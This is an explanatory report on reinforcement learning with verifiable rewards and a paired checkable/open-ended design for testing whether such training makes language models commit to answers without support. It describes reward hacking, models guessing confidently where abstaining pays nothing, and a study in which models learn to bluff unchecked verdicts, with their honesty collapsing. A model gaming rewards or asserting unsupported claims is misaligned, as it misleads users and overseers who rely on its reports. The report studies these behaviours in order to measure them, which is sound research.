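# Testing whether training on checkable answers changes how language models handle open-ended requests: the paired-version design

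## Checkable tasks, open-ended requests and training on right answers

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, solve problems and hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a post-training method. The model samples answers to a question, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and the training reinforces the accepted ones. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check large numbers of answers with little effort, and it has produced much of the recent progress of language models in those fields.

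Many requests to language models have no answer key, such as requests for advice on a business decision, a reading of a poem, or a plan for a difficult conversation with a landlord. The worry is that habits rewarded in training on exam questions carry over to these requests. Researchers call this transfer, meaning a change in behaviour that training causes on tasks it did not reward. One way to look for it is to write the same problem twice, once with a checkable answer and once as an open-ended request, and give both versions to the model before and after training.

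### How the training works

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*, though they noted that others had already trained models on mathematics in much the same way. Reinforcement learning for language models had mostly used a second, trained model to score each response. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier, a program or model that compares the final answer with a reference and returns the reward.

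DeepSeek-AI described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step uses 32 questions with known answers. The model writes 16 responses to each question, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. The model's template includes instructions to reason first and then state the answer in a marked place, such as a box for a mathematical result. Code called the answer extractor finds this answer, and the verifier compares it with the reference answer. In the basic form of the method, described in *ReSyn* (2026), a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

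Next comes the update. DeepSeek-AI used GRPO, a method that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses to one question, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one step. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every response scores zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with these rewards alone, and over 10,400 such steps its accuracy on a 2024 American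 school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek-AI also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but otherwise only the final answer counted. Two responses that give the same boxed number get the same reward, even if one reasons carefully and the other reaches it by luck, or if only one adds a caveat after the box.

Verifiers check and score responses in different ways. For school arithmetic problems, Lambert and colleagues compared the last number in the response with the label. For instructions with constraints, such as a required format, they wrote a separate check for each type of constraint. They rewarded a correct response with 10 rather than 1, based on pilot runs. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the mathematics verifier normalises the boxed expression before testing for equivalence, and a maze verifier plays out the proposed moves to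 check whether they reach the goal. Some verifiers are language models, such as the small one Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used in *Where and What to Reward?* for questions from many subjects. It gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when it could extract no final answer.

The older approach, still in wide use, trains the language model with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a whole response without a reference answer. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and train the reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because no step needs a single right answer, the method also works for conversation, writing and advice. A response that lays out two options or asks a question back can score well if the preference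 data favoured such responses. The judgements don't have to come directly from people. For its helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-AI used one of its earlier models to compare the responses, and kept 66,000 pairs.

A language model trained against a reward model can find responses that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI gave this as its reason for not using trained reward models on its reasoning tasks.

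Production pipelines often combine the two kinds of reward, as Yin and colleagues point out. The last reinforcement-learning stage for the finished DeepSeek-R1, as opposed to the experimental R1-Zero, ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek-AI added preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because longer exposure risked reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* (2026) put a reward-model stage after its other training and left out prompts with complex constraints because the reward model could not judge them reliably. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used verifiers on checkable tasks and a reward model that writes out its reasoning on the rest. On those other tasks, it gave zero reward to responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims.

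A third, newer kind of reward uses rubrics. A rubric breaks the quality of a response into separate criteria, and an LLM judge (a language model that classifies or grades another model's responses) assesses each one (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI dropped the older reward models that return only a number and used rubrics and a judging model for tasks that are hard to verify. The term RLVR is also used more broadly now. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies it to a single training stage that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

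A typical finished assistant has been trained on several rewards, so its behaviour on an open-ended request cannot by itself show which of them is responsible. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception, a released model whose reinforcement-learning stage used no reward model because every prompt had an unambiguous check that a program could run.

### One problem in two versions

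The checkable version of a problem has one right answer that a verifier can mark, while the open-ended version has no single right answer. The difference is in the task, and both versions can use the same facts.

In a hypothetical example, a small company has tested two designs of a web page. Of the 150 visitors who saw the old design, 12 signed up, compared with 18 of the 150 who saw the new one.

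In the checkable version, the user asks which design had the higher sign-up rate in the test. The old design had 12 sign-ups out of 150, or 8%, and the new design had 18 out of 150, or 12%, so the answer is the new design. A verifier with "new" as its reference can mark any response instantly. A response that declines to choose is wrong, because simple division gives the answer.

The open-ended version gives the same figures and asks what the company should do about the page. Now the gap between 8% and 12% is only the start, since it may be an accident of who happened to visit. A standard check supposes that both designs really convert at the same rate and asks how surprising the observed gap would then be. Pooling the two groups gives 30 sign-ups from 300 visitors, or 10%, and the standard error of the difference is

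$$\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{150} + \tfrac{1}{150}\right)} \approx 0.035.$$

The observed difference of 0.04 is about 1.15 standard errors, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.25. If the designs were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up in about one test out of four. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly 3 percentage points in favour of the old design to 11 in favour of the new. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 12% at the usual 5% threshold, the company would need about 880 visitors for each design, rather than the 150 it had.

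So a response to the open-ended version that declares the new design the winner, perhaps adding that it converts 50% better, is premature, even though "new design" is the correct answer to the checkable version. The facts are the same in both, but the checkable version is about what happened in the sample, while the open-ended one calls for a judgement about future visitors and the company's choices, which the sample supports only weakly.

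That does not mean the company should keep the old page. If the new design costs nothing to adopt and the company has to choose today, the new design is the better bet, because a person with no prior view about either design would put the chance that it is better at roughly 87%. A good response might recommend the new design under those conditions. It might also recommend running the test for longer, or ask what a switch would cost and whether the site assigned visitors to the designs at random. Several different responses would be good, and a verifier that compares them with a single reference answer would mark most of them wrong.

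Researchers who want to extend RLVR to open-ended work have also run into this problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a right-or-wrong reward is too coarse when a response can meet some requirements and miss others. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) works around the lack of an unambiguous correct answer by rewriting open-ended material as multiple-choice questions, which a verifier can mark. This makes the training possible, but it also turns the open-ended request into a checkable one, in which the model picks from a list instead of working out what to offer the user.

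### The habits at issue

In this report, commitment means giving one definite answer or conclusion without asking questions, abstaining, stating conditions or offering alternatives. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying what is missing or unknown.

The suspicion about RLVR concerns four habits, and the web page can illustrate all of them:

- Committing to one answer: the response names the new design as the winner and leaves it there.
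- Filling in missing facts: it takes for granted that the site assigned visitors at random, or that switching is free, though the request mentions neither.
- Not asking: it never raises the question of how long the test could continue or what a sign-up is worth.
- Stopping once something looks like a final answer: it works out 12% against 8% and ends before checking whether chance could explain the gap.

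All four are harmless on a well-posed exam question, and most are useful. The question supplies the facts, nobody is there to answer a clarifying question, and the first sound result is usually the one the verifier accepts. Developers often select training questions of this kind. StepFun's team, for instance, restricted its scientific training data to unambiguous questions with a single determinable solution. A model trained only on such questions never sees a case where asking or abstaining would have been better. Whether a right-or-wrong reward also pushes it towards guessing is a separate question.

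There is some evidence that the first habit is real. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that models left without an extractable answer. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional assistant, left 480, while DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI built on the same base model, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy better, but its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was only modest. Tu and colleagues describe the general pattern as a shift from "I don't know" to assertive errors.

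These figures do not isolate the effect of RLVR. R1 also went through supervised training and reward-model training, so any of the stages could have contributed. Tu and colleagues write that such drawbacks are "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR", and their comparison supports this. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction-following model left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size and family that had learned from worked reasoning examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own, left 102. The worked examples came from DeepSeek-R1, though, so the model trained on them may have copied a habit that reinforcement learning had produced in R1.

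The other habits are less certain, and some training practices counter them. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained models to use software tools on 13,517 examples, of which 1,500 (about 11%) concerned clarification. Failing to ask for clarification is therefore not inherent to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. RLVR also doesn't simply make models hasty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and in them it rechecked steps and tried alternative approaches. If it stops too soon on an open-ended request, a general reluctance to keep working is unlikely to be the cause. It is more likely that the model considers alternatives in its reasoning but gives only one final answer.

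Users also often want commitment. Someone who asks for a café name may be glad of one good name and annoyed by a list of questions. A person with a burning pan needs one instruction. Even for the web page, "keep the test running until each design has had about 880 visitors" is a definite and defensible recommendation. A model that hedged every reply would score low on commitment and be of little use. The test is meant to find out whether the training produces commitment where the request does not support it, such as a verdict on which design is better based on 30 sign-ups from 300 visitors.

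## How the paired comparison works

The design requires a set of problem pairs and two saved copies (checkpoints) of one language model, one from just before RLVR and one from just after. Researchers present each version of a problem in a fresh conversation so that one version can't influence the response to the other. They then use the same rule to label every response as committed or not. A wrong answer to a checkable version still counts as committed if the model states it flatly, because the label records whether the model settled on one answer, regardless of whether it is correct.

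### Four commitment rates

Two versions and two checkpoints make four cells, and the commitment rate of a cell is the share of its responses that commit. In an invented case with 200 pairs, the results might look like this:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable versions | 80% (160 of 200) | 96% (192 of 200) | +16 points |
| Open-ended versions | 30% (60 of 200) | 62% (124 of 200) | +32 points |
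| Gap between versions | 50 points | 34 points | −16 points |

Let $K_0$ and $K_1$ be the commitment rates on the checkable versions before and after training, and $O_0$ and $O_1$ the rates on the open-ended ones. The two changes are

$$\Delta_K = K_1 - K_0, \qquad \Delta_O = O_1 - O_0,$$

and the gap between the versions moves by

$$(K_1 - O_1) - (K_0 - O_0) = \Delta_K - \Delta_O.$$

Statisticians call this last quantity an interaction. It measures how much the effect of the training depends on the version, and here it is 16 − 32 = −16 points.

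A team that tested only the trained model would find 62% commitment on open-ended requests but couldn't tell whether the model behaved that way before training. If the team also tested the earlier model, but only on the open-ended versions, it would see the rise from 30% to 62%. It still couldn't tell whether the model had become more definite about everything or had stopped treating open-ended requests differently from checkable ones.

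Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, used a closely related design to study answer formats. They trained some copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to put the final answer in a box and others to put it after four hash marks, then tested every copy under both instructions on 1,319 school arithmetic questions. The starting model, which served as the shared reference, followed the hash-mark instruction in 95.45% of its responses. After one of the runs with boxed answers, that figure was 74 percentage points lower. Without the starting figure, they could not have known whether training had damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction or the model had never had it. Every question had a single right answer, so the experiment does not directly test open-ended requests.

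### Percentage points and log-odds

In percentage points, the gap in the invented case shrinks from 50 to 34, which suggests that the trained model distinguishes less between a question with one answer and a request without one. The same data give the opposite impression in log-odds. The odds of commitment are the committed share divided by the uncommitted share, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Before training, the gap in log-odds is

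$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 1.386 + 0.847 \approx 2.23,$$

and after training it is

$$\ln\frac{0.96}{0.04} - \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 3.178 - 0.490 \approx 2.69.$$

Both calculations are right. They give different results because the checkable rate rises from 80% to 96%, and a 16-point rise that close to 100% is a much larger change in log-odds than the same rise near 50%.

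This is a familiar problem in statistics. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) defines "no interaction" separately for differences, ratios and odds ratios, and notes that an effect can be uniform on one scale and uneven on another. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) also gives separate definitions for yes-or-no outcomes.

If training had shifted both versions equally in percentage points, the open-ended rate would have risen from 30% to 46%. If it had shifted them equally in log-odds, multiplying the odds by six as it did on the checkable versions, the rate would have risen to 72%. The invented result of 62% is therefore a larger shift than on the checkable versions when measured in points, but a smaller one in log-odds.

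Log-odds may be closer to how the training works. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) analysed single GRPO steps for a model that chooses between two verdicts. They found that, to first order, an update on one problem shifts the log-odds of the verdict on other problems. So if RLVR gives a general push towards commitment, it might look more even in log-odds than in points. But points are closer to what users experience, since a rise of 32 points means that 32 more open-ended requests in every 100 get a single definite answer.

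On either scale, the gap doesn't show how much the rate on the open-ended versions rose. Suppose RLVR had raised both rates by 16 points, to 96% and 46%. The gap would still be 50 points and the interaction in points would be zero, yet the model would commit on 16 more of every 100 open-ended requests. People who worry about transfer have this kind of general spread in mind. So researchers should report the open-ended change separately, next to all four rates, and use the gap only for the narrower question of whether the model still distinguishes the two kinds of request.

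### The requests behind the rise

Both checkpoints received the same 200 open-ended requests, so the team can compare the model's responses to each request before and after training. The model committed on 60 requests before training and 124 after, a net gain of 64. If it newly committed on 70 requests and stopped committing on 6, then it committed both times on 54 and neither time on the remaining 70.

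McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the requests on which the behaviour changed. If training had no overall effect in either direction, those 76 changes would split about evenly. With $b$ new commitments and $c$ lost ones, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-6)^2}{70+6} \approx 53.9.$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the direction of this change is not in serious doubt. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 25 to 39 points.

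The same 32 points could also come from 100 new commitments and 36 lost ones. The statistic would then be about 30.1, which is still decisive. But the training would have changed the response to 136 requests, and the 36 losses would be worth examining separately.

Some of the changes will be noise because sampling is partly random. A model that commits on a request half the time will appear to switch in half of all before-and-after comparisons, even if the training had no effect. Sampling several responses per request gives a rate at which the model commits on each one. For graded scores like these, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the requests with replacement and recomputes the change each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the change is. The procedure also works for the interaction,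 as long as each resample keeps both versions of a pair and both checkpoints together.

### The control run

The four cells can show that the model changed during RLVR, but not that the right-or-wrong reward caused the change. Any further training might have done it. The model also saw thousands of mathematics prompts, practised long responses and learned a new template, any of which could affect how it answers a request for advice.

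The design therefore needs a third factor, the reward. A second run starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the same number of steps, but a different reward. The effect that belongs to the verifier is the difference between the two changes:

$$\Delta_O^{\text{verifier}} - \Delta_O^{\text{control}} = O_1^{\text{verifier}} - O_1^{\text{control}}.$$

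Both runs start at the same rate, so it cancels out in the comparison. If the control run in the invented example raised open-ended commitment from 30% to 50%, 20 points of the verifier run's 32-point increase would also have occurred with the other reward, and only 12 would be specific to the verifier.

The starting rate still matters for interpreting the difference. The same 12-point difference would appear if the verifier run left commitment at 30% while the control lowered it to 18%. In that case, training with the verifier would not have changed the commitment rate, and the other reward would have made the model more cautious.

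An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. They measured the quality of open-ended responses with AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judging model compares each response with one from a reference system. Training with a verifier on mathematics prompts raised the win rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training with a reward model on the same prompts raised it to 34.3%, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with the verifier. Without that comparison, the first result would look like strong transfer from checkable answers to conversation. The starting model had no post-training, and a good part of the rise may reflect learning to respond like an assistant. AlpacaEval measures quality rather than commitment, but a change in commitment could also have a cause other than the verifier.

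*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a similar trap with paired problems. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised their solve rate from 0.10 to 0.28. To look for transfer, the study paired each training problem with a much easier one that needed the same physics and method in a new setting. It found an excess associated with the problems that had earned reward in training, which could have been mistaken for transfer. However, a supervised fine-tuned model that had never trained on those problems showed part of the same excess, because the problems that earned reward also differed in kind from the rest. The paper concludes that the study did not show transfer but can't rule out partial transfer.

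No single control is neutral. A reward model may itself favor or penalize commitment, and one that penalizes overconfident claims, like the one behind Step 3.5 Flash, would make RLVR look worse by comparison. Random rewards, which Bottman and Oblomkov used with the same average reward at the start, avoid this bias but give the model nothing to improve towards. A team with the resources for two controls would benefit from running both.

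### What pairing removes

Researchers can also compare structured and open problems without pairing them. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 192,212 reasoning traces, the written-out working of models on problems in text, images and sound. They then had a language model sort the problems into 13 types, from well-structured ones, such as algorithms, to ill-structured ones, such as design tasks and dilemmas. Average accuracy was 62.4% on well-structured problems, 51.7% on intermediate ones and 57.5% on ill-structured ones.

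Models scored about five points lower on ill-structured problems, which have no single answer, but each class contained different problems, so the gap could come from differences in subject or difficulty. Only 539 of the 10,597 text problems were ill-structured. The main collection contained almost no dilemmas, so Li and colleagues added 290 questions based on biomedical and geopolitical claims, which probably make up about half of the ill-structured set. The dip on intermediate problems also suggests that accuracy does not simply fall as structure decreases.

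The grading also differed, because an LLM judge compared responses to checkable problems with the known answer and responses to the others with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of 57.5% on ill-structured problems therefore means something closer to "about as good as Claude's response" than to "correct". These differences are not a flaw in the study's main work of cataloguing which elements of reasoning appear in the traces. Li and colleagues did match the problems when they compared people with models, giving the same 30 to both.

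The two versions in a pair share the same subject, the same facts and most of the reading difficulty, so these cannot explain a gap between the versions. Comparing the same pairs before and after training rules out further explanations. If some of the open-ended requests naturally invite a definite answer, they do so at both checkpoints, so this effect cancels out of the measured change.

### Writing the pairs

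The comparison depends on how closely the two versions match. They should contain the same facts and differ only in the question, as in the web-page example. Bottman and Oblomkov show how close the match can be when a program generates the problems. Their logic puzzles ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They turned each puzzle whose conclusion follows into one whose conclusion does not by replacing one term in one rule, which kept the length and the number of facts and rules the same. Both versions still have a right answer, so neither is open-ended, and nobody can turn a request for advice into an exam question with such a small edit. But keeping the change in wording as small as possible still leaves fewer rival explanations for a difference in the model's responses.

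Open-ended requests tend to get longer because writers add a little background to make them sound natural. The extra sentences give the model more to discuss, so it is better to put the same background into both versions.

A formatting instruction that appears in only one version can ruin a pair. If the checkable version ends with a request to put the final answer in a box and the open-ended version doesn't, that request alone may explain the gap between the responses. Adding it to both versions creates another problem, because a box has room for only one answer and pushes the open-ended response towards committing to one. The safest choice is to leave the request out of both versions and have a person or an LLM judge read the full response, although judges and answer extractors also make errors.

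Even small changes in wording affect measured commitment. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) measured how strongly four models committed to an answer on logic questions. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no" lowered the measure by 0.05 to 0.08, and the longer words "entailed" and "refuted" lowered it by a further 0.04 to 0.08. The models' ranking stayed the same, which is reassuring for studies that only rank models, but a study that measures commitment before and after a change must keep the wording fixed.

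Reviewers other than the writer should also confirm that the open-ended version has no single right response. A request can look open but have one clearly best answer, in which case a model isn't wrong to commit to it. The reviewers should judge the request alone, before any model has responded to it, and the team should drop or rewrite any request they disagree about. For the checkable version, reviewers should confirm that there is exactly one answer and that the request includes enough facts to reach it.

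Finally, the set needs some open-ended requests to which a definite answer is right. Otherwise a model that hedges on everything would get a perfect score. Bottman and Oblomkov's main measure had the same problem. It covered only the cases that needed a particular one of the two verdicts and measured how often the model gave it, so a model that always gave that verdict would score 100%. On their programming task, they also reported how the model treated the other cases. *Coherence Under Commitment* makes a related point by comparing two scores. Qwen2.5-3B ranked first on the score that measured only coherence, TinyLlama ranked first on the one that measured only commitment, and each score missed a failure that the other could detect.

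Requests where the evidence justifies a firm recommendation are easy to make from existing pairs. If the web-page test had 15,000 visitors for each design instead of 150, with the same sign-up rates, the new design would be better beyond reasonable doubt, and a plain recommendation would be a good response. A good model should commit much more often on this strengthened version than on the original. If commitment on the strengthened requests was already near 100% and RLVR raises it on the originals, the training has made the model worse at telling the two apart.

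### Partial pairs

No published study appears to combine matched versions, a comparison of the same model before and after RLVR, a control reward and truly open-ended requests. Chang and colleagues use a similar layout, but they vary the answer format. Most of the available evidence comes from pairs that change a checkable problem in a simpler way, and these pairs fall into three main types.

In some studies, researchers delete a fact that the answer depends on, such as the price in a question about total cost, and check whether the model points out that it is missing. These unanswerable versions are easy to produce and mark because abstaining is clearly the right response. For the same reason, they only partly stand in for open-ended requests. A request for business advice may include every relevant fact and still have no single solution, and refusing to answer would be as unhelpful as false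 certainty. A model could learn to spot missing numbers without becoming more careful with advice.

Other pairs contrast a question that has one valid answer, such as "Which river runs through Vienna?", with one that has several, such as "Name a city on the Danube." The second question includes all the information needed to answer it, and a single city is an acceptable answer, so a model that commits to one city in a response hasn't made a mistake. The comparison therefore depends on the spread of answers over many samples. If a model named six different cities before training but names Vienna every time afterward, the training has narrowed its output. This matters to users who want ideas or alternatives, but it doesn't show that the model commits to answers without adequate support.

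A third type removes the options from a multiple-choice question, so the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. This is the closest match of the three because the facts and the right answer stay the same. The comparison can show whether a model depends on having a list to pick from. But because the question is still checkable, the comparison doesn't test how the model judges whether a request supports one answer at all.

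### How many pairs, and how many training runs

The 32-point rise in the invented case is enormous, and a real effect could be much smaller. Kotawala gives the number of paired items that a comparison needs. If $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance of the item-by-item difference, then

$$N^* = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values sum to about 2.80. In Kotawala's worked example, the rates are 65% and 60%, the correlation between the two results on an item is 0.30, and the comparison requires 1,028 items. Users of three common calculators can easily get half that number by applying the correction for pairing to a figure meant for a single group.

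The number of pairs needed depends on both the net difference and how many requests change in each direction. In the invented example, where 38% of requests changed, about 21 pairs would have been enough to detect the 32-point rise. Detecting a 5-point rise would take nearly 1,200 pairs with the same amount of switching, but about 460 if only 15% of requests changed. This is a good reason to reduce random switching by taking several responses per request.

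The control comparison needs more pairs than the before-and-after comparison because the difference is usually smaller. With rates of 62% and 50% and a correlation of 0.30, the formula gives about 185 pairs, so 200 would be just enough. If the difference were half as large, 62% against 56%, the comparison would need about 740. A change in the gap between versions is even harder to detect because it combines the noise from two changes. If, in the invented case, 36 checkable items had become committed and 4 had stopped being committed, and the changes on the two versions of a pair were unrelated, detecting a 5-point change in the gap would take about 1,400 pairs.

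Kotawala's survey of public rankings suggests that researchers often test on fewer items than the formula requires. Among 40 comparisons between models on one leaderboard, all seven with a difference of 2 points or less had too few items, as did four of the ten with differences between 2 and 5 points. One difference of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions passed a standard significance test ($p = 0.049$), although the comparison had only about half the required items. On the same data, the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired one.

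Items on similar topics carry less information than independent ones. With clusters of average size $m$ and a correlation of $\text{ICC}$ between the differences within a cluster, the required number of items grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}$. If a team writes 200 pairs from 20 scenarios, ten per scenario, and the correlation is 0.1, the pairs carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. For two neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subjects, Kotawala's estimate of the required number rose from 432 items to 13,621 after accounting for clustering by subject.

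Adding more pairs does not reduce the variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues repeated their boxed-answer training five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. Use of the requested hash-mark format changed by −35.33, −69.83, +2.50, −35.94 and −74.37 points. With 1,319 questions, the sampling error on each figure is only about 1.5 points, but the standard deviation across runs is 31. A team that had trained only the third model would have concluded that the problem did not exist. The average change, a drop of about 43 points, still has a standard error of about 14. If commitment varies as much between runs, a team with one verifier run and one control run cannot attribute a 12-point difference to the reward, however many pairs it has written.

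## Why a right-or-wrong reward should favour committing to an answer

The simplest reason to expect RLVR to raise commitment is that guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In basic RLVR, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better even when $p$ is only 2%.

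### The case for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader awards only 1 or 0, and always gives abstentions 0, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Asking for clarification also scores 0. The proof concerns benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey give no credit for "I don't know". A verifier in RLVR scores responses in the same way, so the argument also applies to training.

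The effect appears on benchmarks such as SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. But o4-mini still scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

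A model doesn't need to know any of this for training to push it towards guessing. Suppose it writes 16 responses to a hard question, of which 8 guess and 8 abstain, and one guess is right. Under the GRPO formula, the correct guess scores about +3.87 and each of the other 15 responses about −0.26. The eight guesses therefore total about +2.07, and the eight abstentions about −2.07. If no guess is right, every response scores zero and nothing changes. Over many questions, these updates can make abstaining less likely but not more likely.

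By the same arithmetic, the reward creates no pressure against abstaining if the model never abstains during training. This may well happen when the training set consists of clean, solvable mathematics problems.

Models also guess before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues analysed a simplified setting with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know". Some of a finished model's confident guessing may therefore predate RLVR.

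The result changes when abstention pays something. Let a correct answer earn $r$, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $b$. Answering is then the better choice when

$$p\,r > b, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{b}{r}.$$

Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when an automatic classifier should decline to decide, is to answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold. A penalty for errors sets such a threshold. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of being correct. This is positive when $p > L/(1+L)$, so a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Plain RLVR has $L = 0$, so its threshold is zero. The incentive to guess therefore comes from the rewards, which a developer can change, and not from automatic checking itself.

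### A claim that pays without a check

Chow's rule describes the best choice for someone who already knows the odds. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether training leads to that choice, using problems with two possible verdicts.

Their code task uses short Python functions. Half are correct, and the other half are buggy twins, each changed in one place so that it fails a hidden test. For example, one function computes the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression, and its twin multiplies the step by $n-2$ instead of $n-1$. The model can answer "correct" with no justification, or "buggy" with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises in steps of 2, the twin returns 7 instead of 9, so that input is a valid counterexample.

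The reward is $b$ for answering "correct" on any program, $r$ for a valid counterexample and 0 for an invalid one. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left the hidden tests out of the reward, although running them would have exposed every bug. A program can pass its tests and still have a bug, so a real reward will sometimes credit the answer "correct" on a buggy program. Every buggy program in the experiment represents such a case.

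Their logic puzzles have the same structure. The model can say that a goal follows from the given facts and rules, which earns 1 with a valid proof and $b$ without one. Or it can say that the goal doesn't follow and list everything that does, which earns $r$ if a checker accepts the list.

On a buggy program, then, "correct" is a bluff that pays $b$ for certain, and "buggy" is an attempt that pays $r$ with probability $p$. In a group of $n$ responses of which $k$ bluff, the expected scores are

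$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

Every mixed group favours the attempt when $pr/b > 1$ and the bluff when $pr/b < 1$. This is Chow's comparison, except that the sure payoff now goes to the unsupported claim instead of the cautious response. The formulas leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which moves the threshold, so the value of 1 doesn't apply directly to a run like DeepSeek-R1's.

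Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training, then trained models on both sides of the threshold in seven conditions: four with puzzles, two with code models and one with school arithmetic. They defined honesty as the share of buggy programs, or of puzzles whose goal doesn't follow, on which the model gave the right verdict. A run survived if honesty was at least 60% at its last evaluation and collapsed if it was at most 20%. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse. In six conditions they found a ratio at which runs collapsed and a higher one at which they survived. The interval between these ratios contained the value 1 in four of the six conditions and lay just below 1 in the other two. Most of these ratios rest on a single training run each, and some of the intervals are wide (0.95 to 2.00 for both code models).

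In the puzzles and programs, both verdicts commit to an answer, so these tasks show whether training favours an unchecked claim over a supported one rather than whether a model stops hedging. The arithmetic condition comes closer to testing hedging. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. Before training, the model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering would earn less on average than "I don't know" once the penalty exceeded about 2.3. At a ratio of 0.94 (a penalty of about 3), the model kept answering. At 0.78 (a penalty of about 9), it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems in both runs.

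That second result goes further than Chow's rule recommends. With a penalty of 9, a model should still answer problems on which it is more than 90% sure, and a model that gets 70% of school arithmetic right is presumably that sure of many problems. The training instead pushed it towards treating every problem the same way. A right-or-wrong reward without a penalty could push a model too far towards answering.

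### The lottery control

The success rate $p$ doesn't stay fixed during training, and Bottman and Oblomkov's control isolates what this does. This is the random reward mentioned earlier, which they call a lottery. It pays $r$ for the honest verdict with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, and ignores whether the counterexample or list is valid. On puzzles whose proofs are two or three levels deep, the runs ended as follows:

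| Proof depth | $pr/b$ | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 1 of 2 runs survived | 1 of 1 collapsed |
| 2 | 0.95 | 4 of 4 recovered, to 68–85% honesty | 4 of 4 collapsed |
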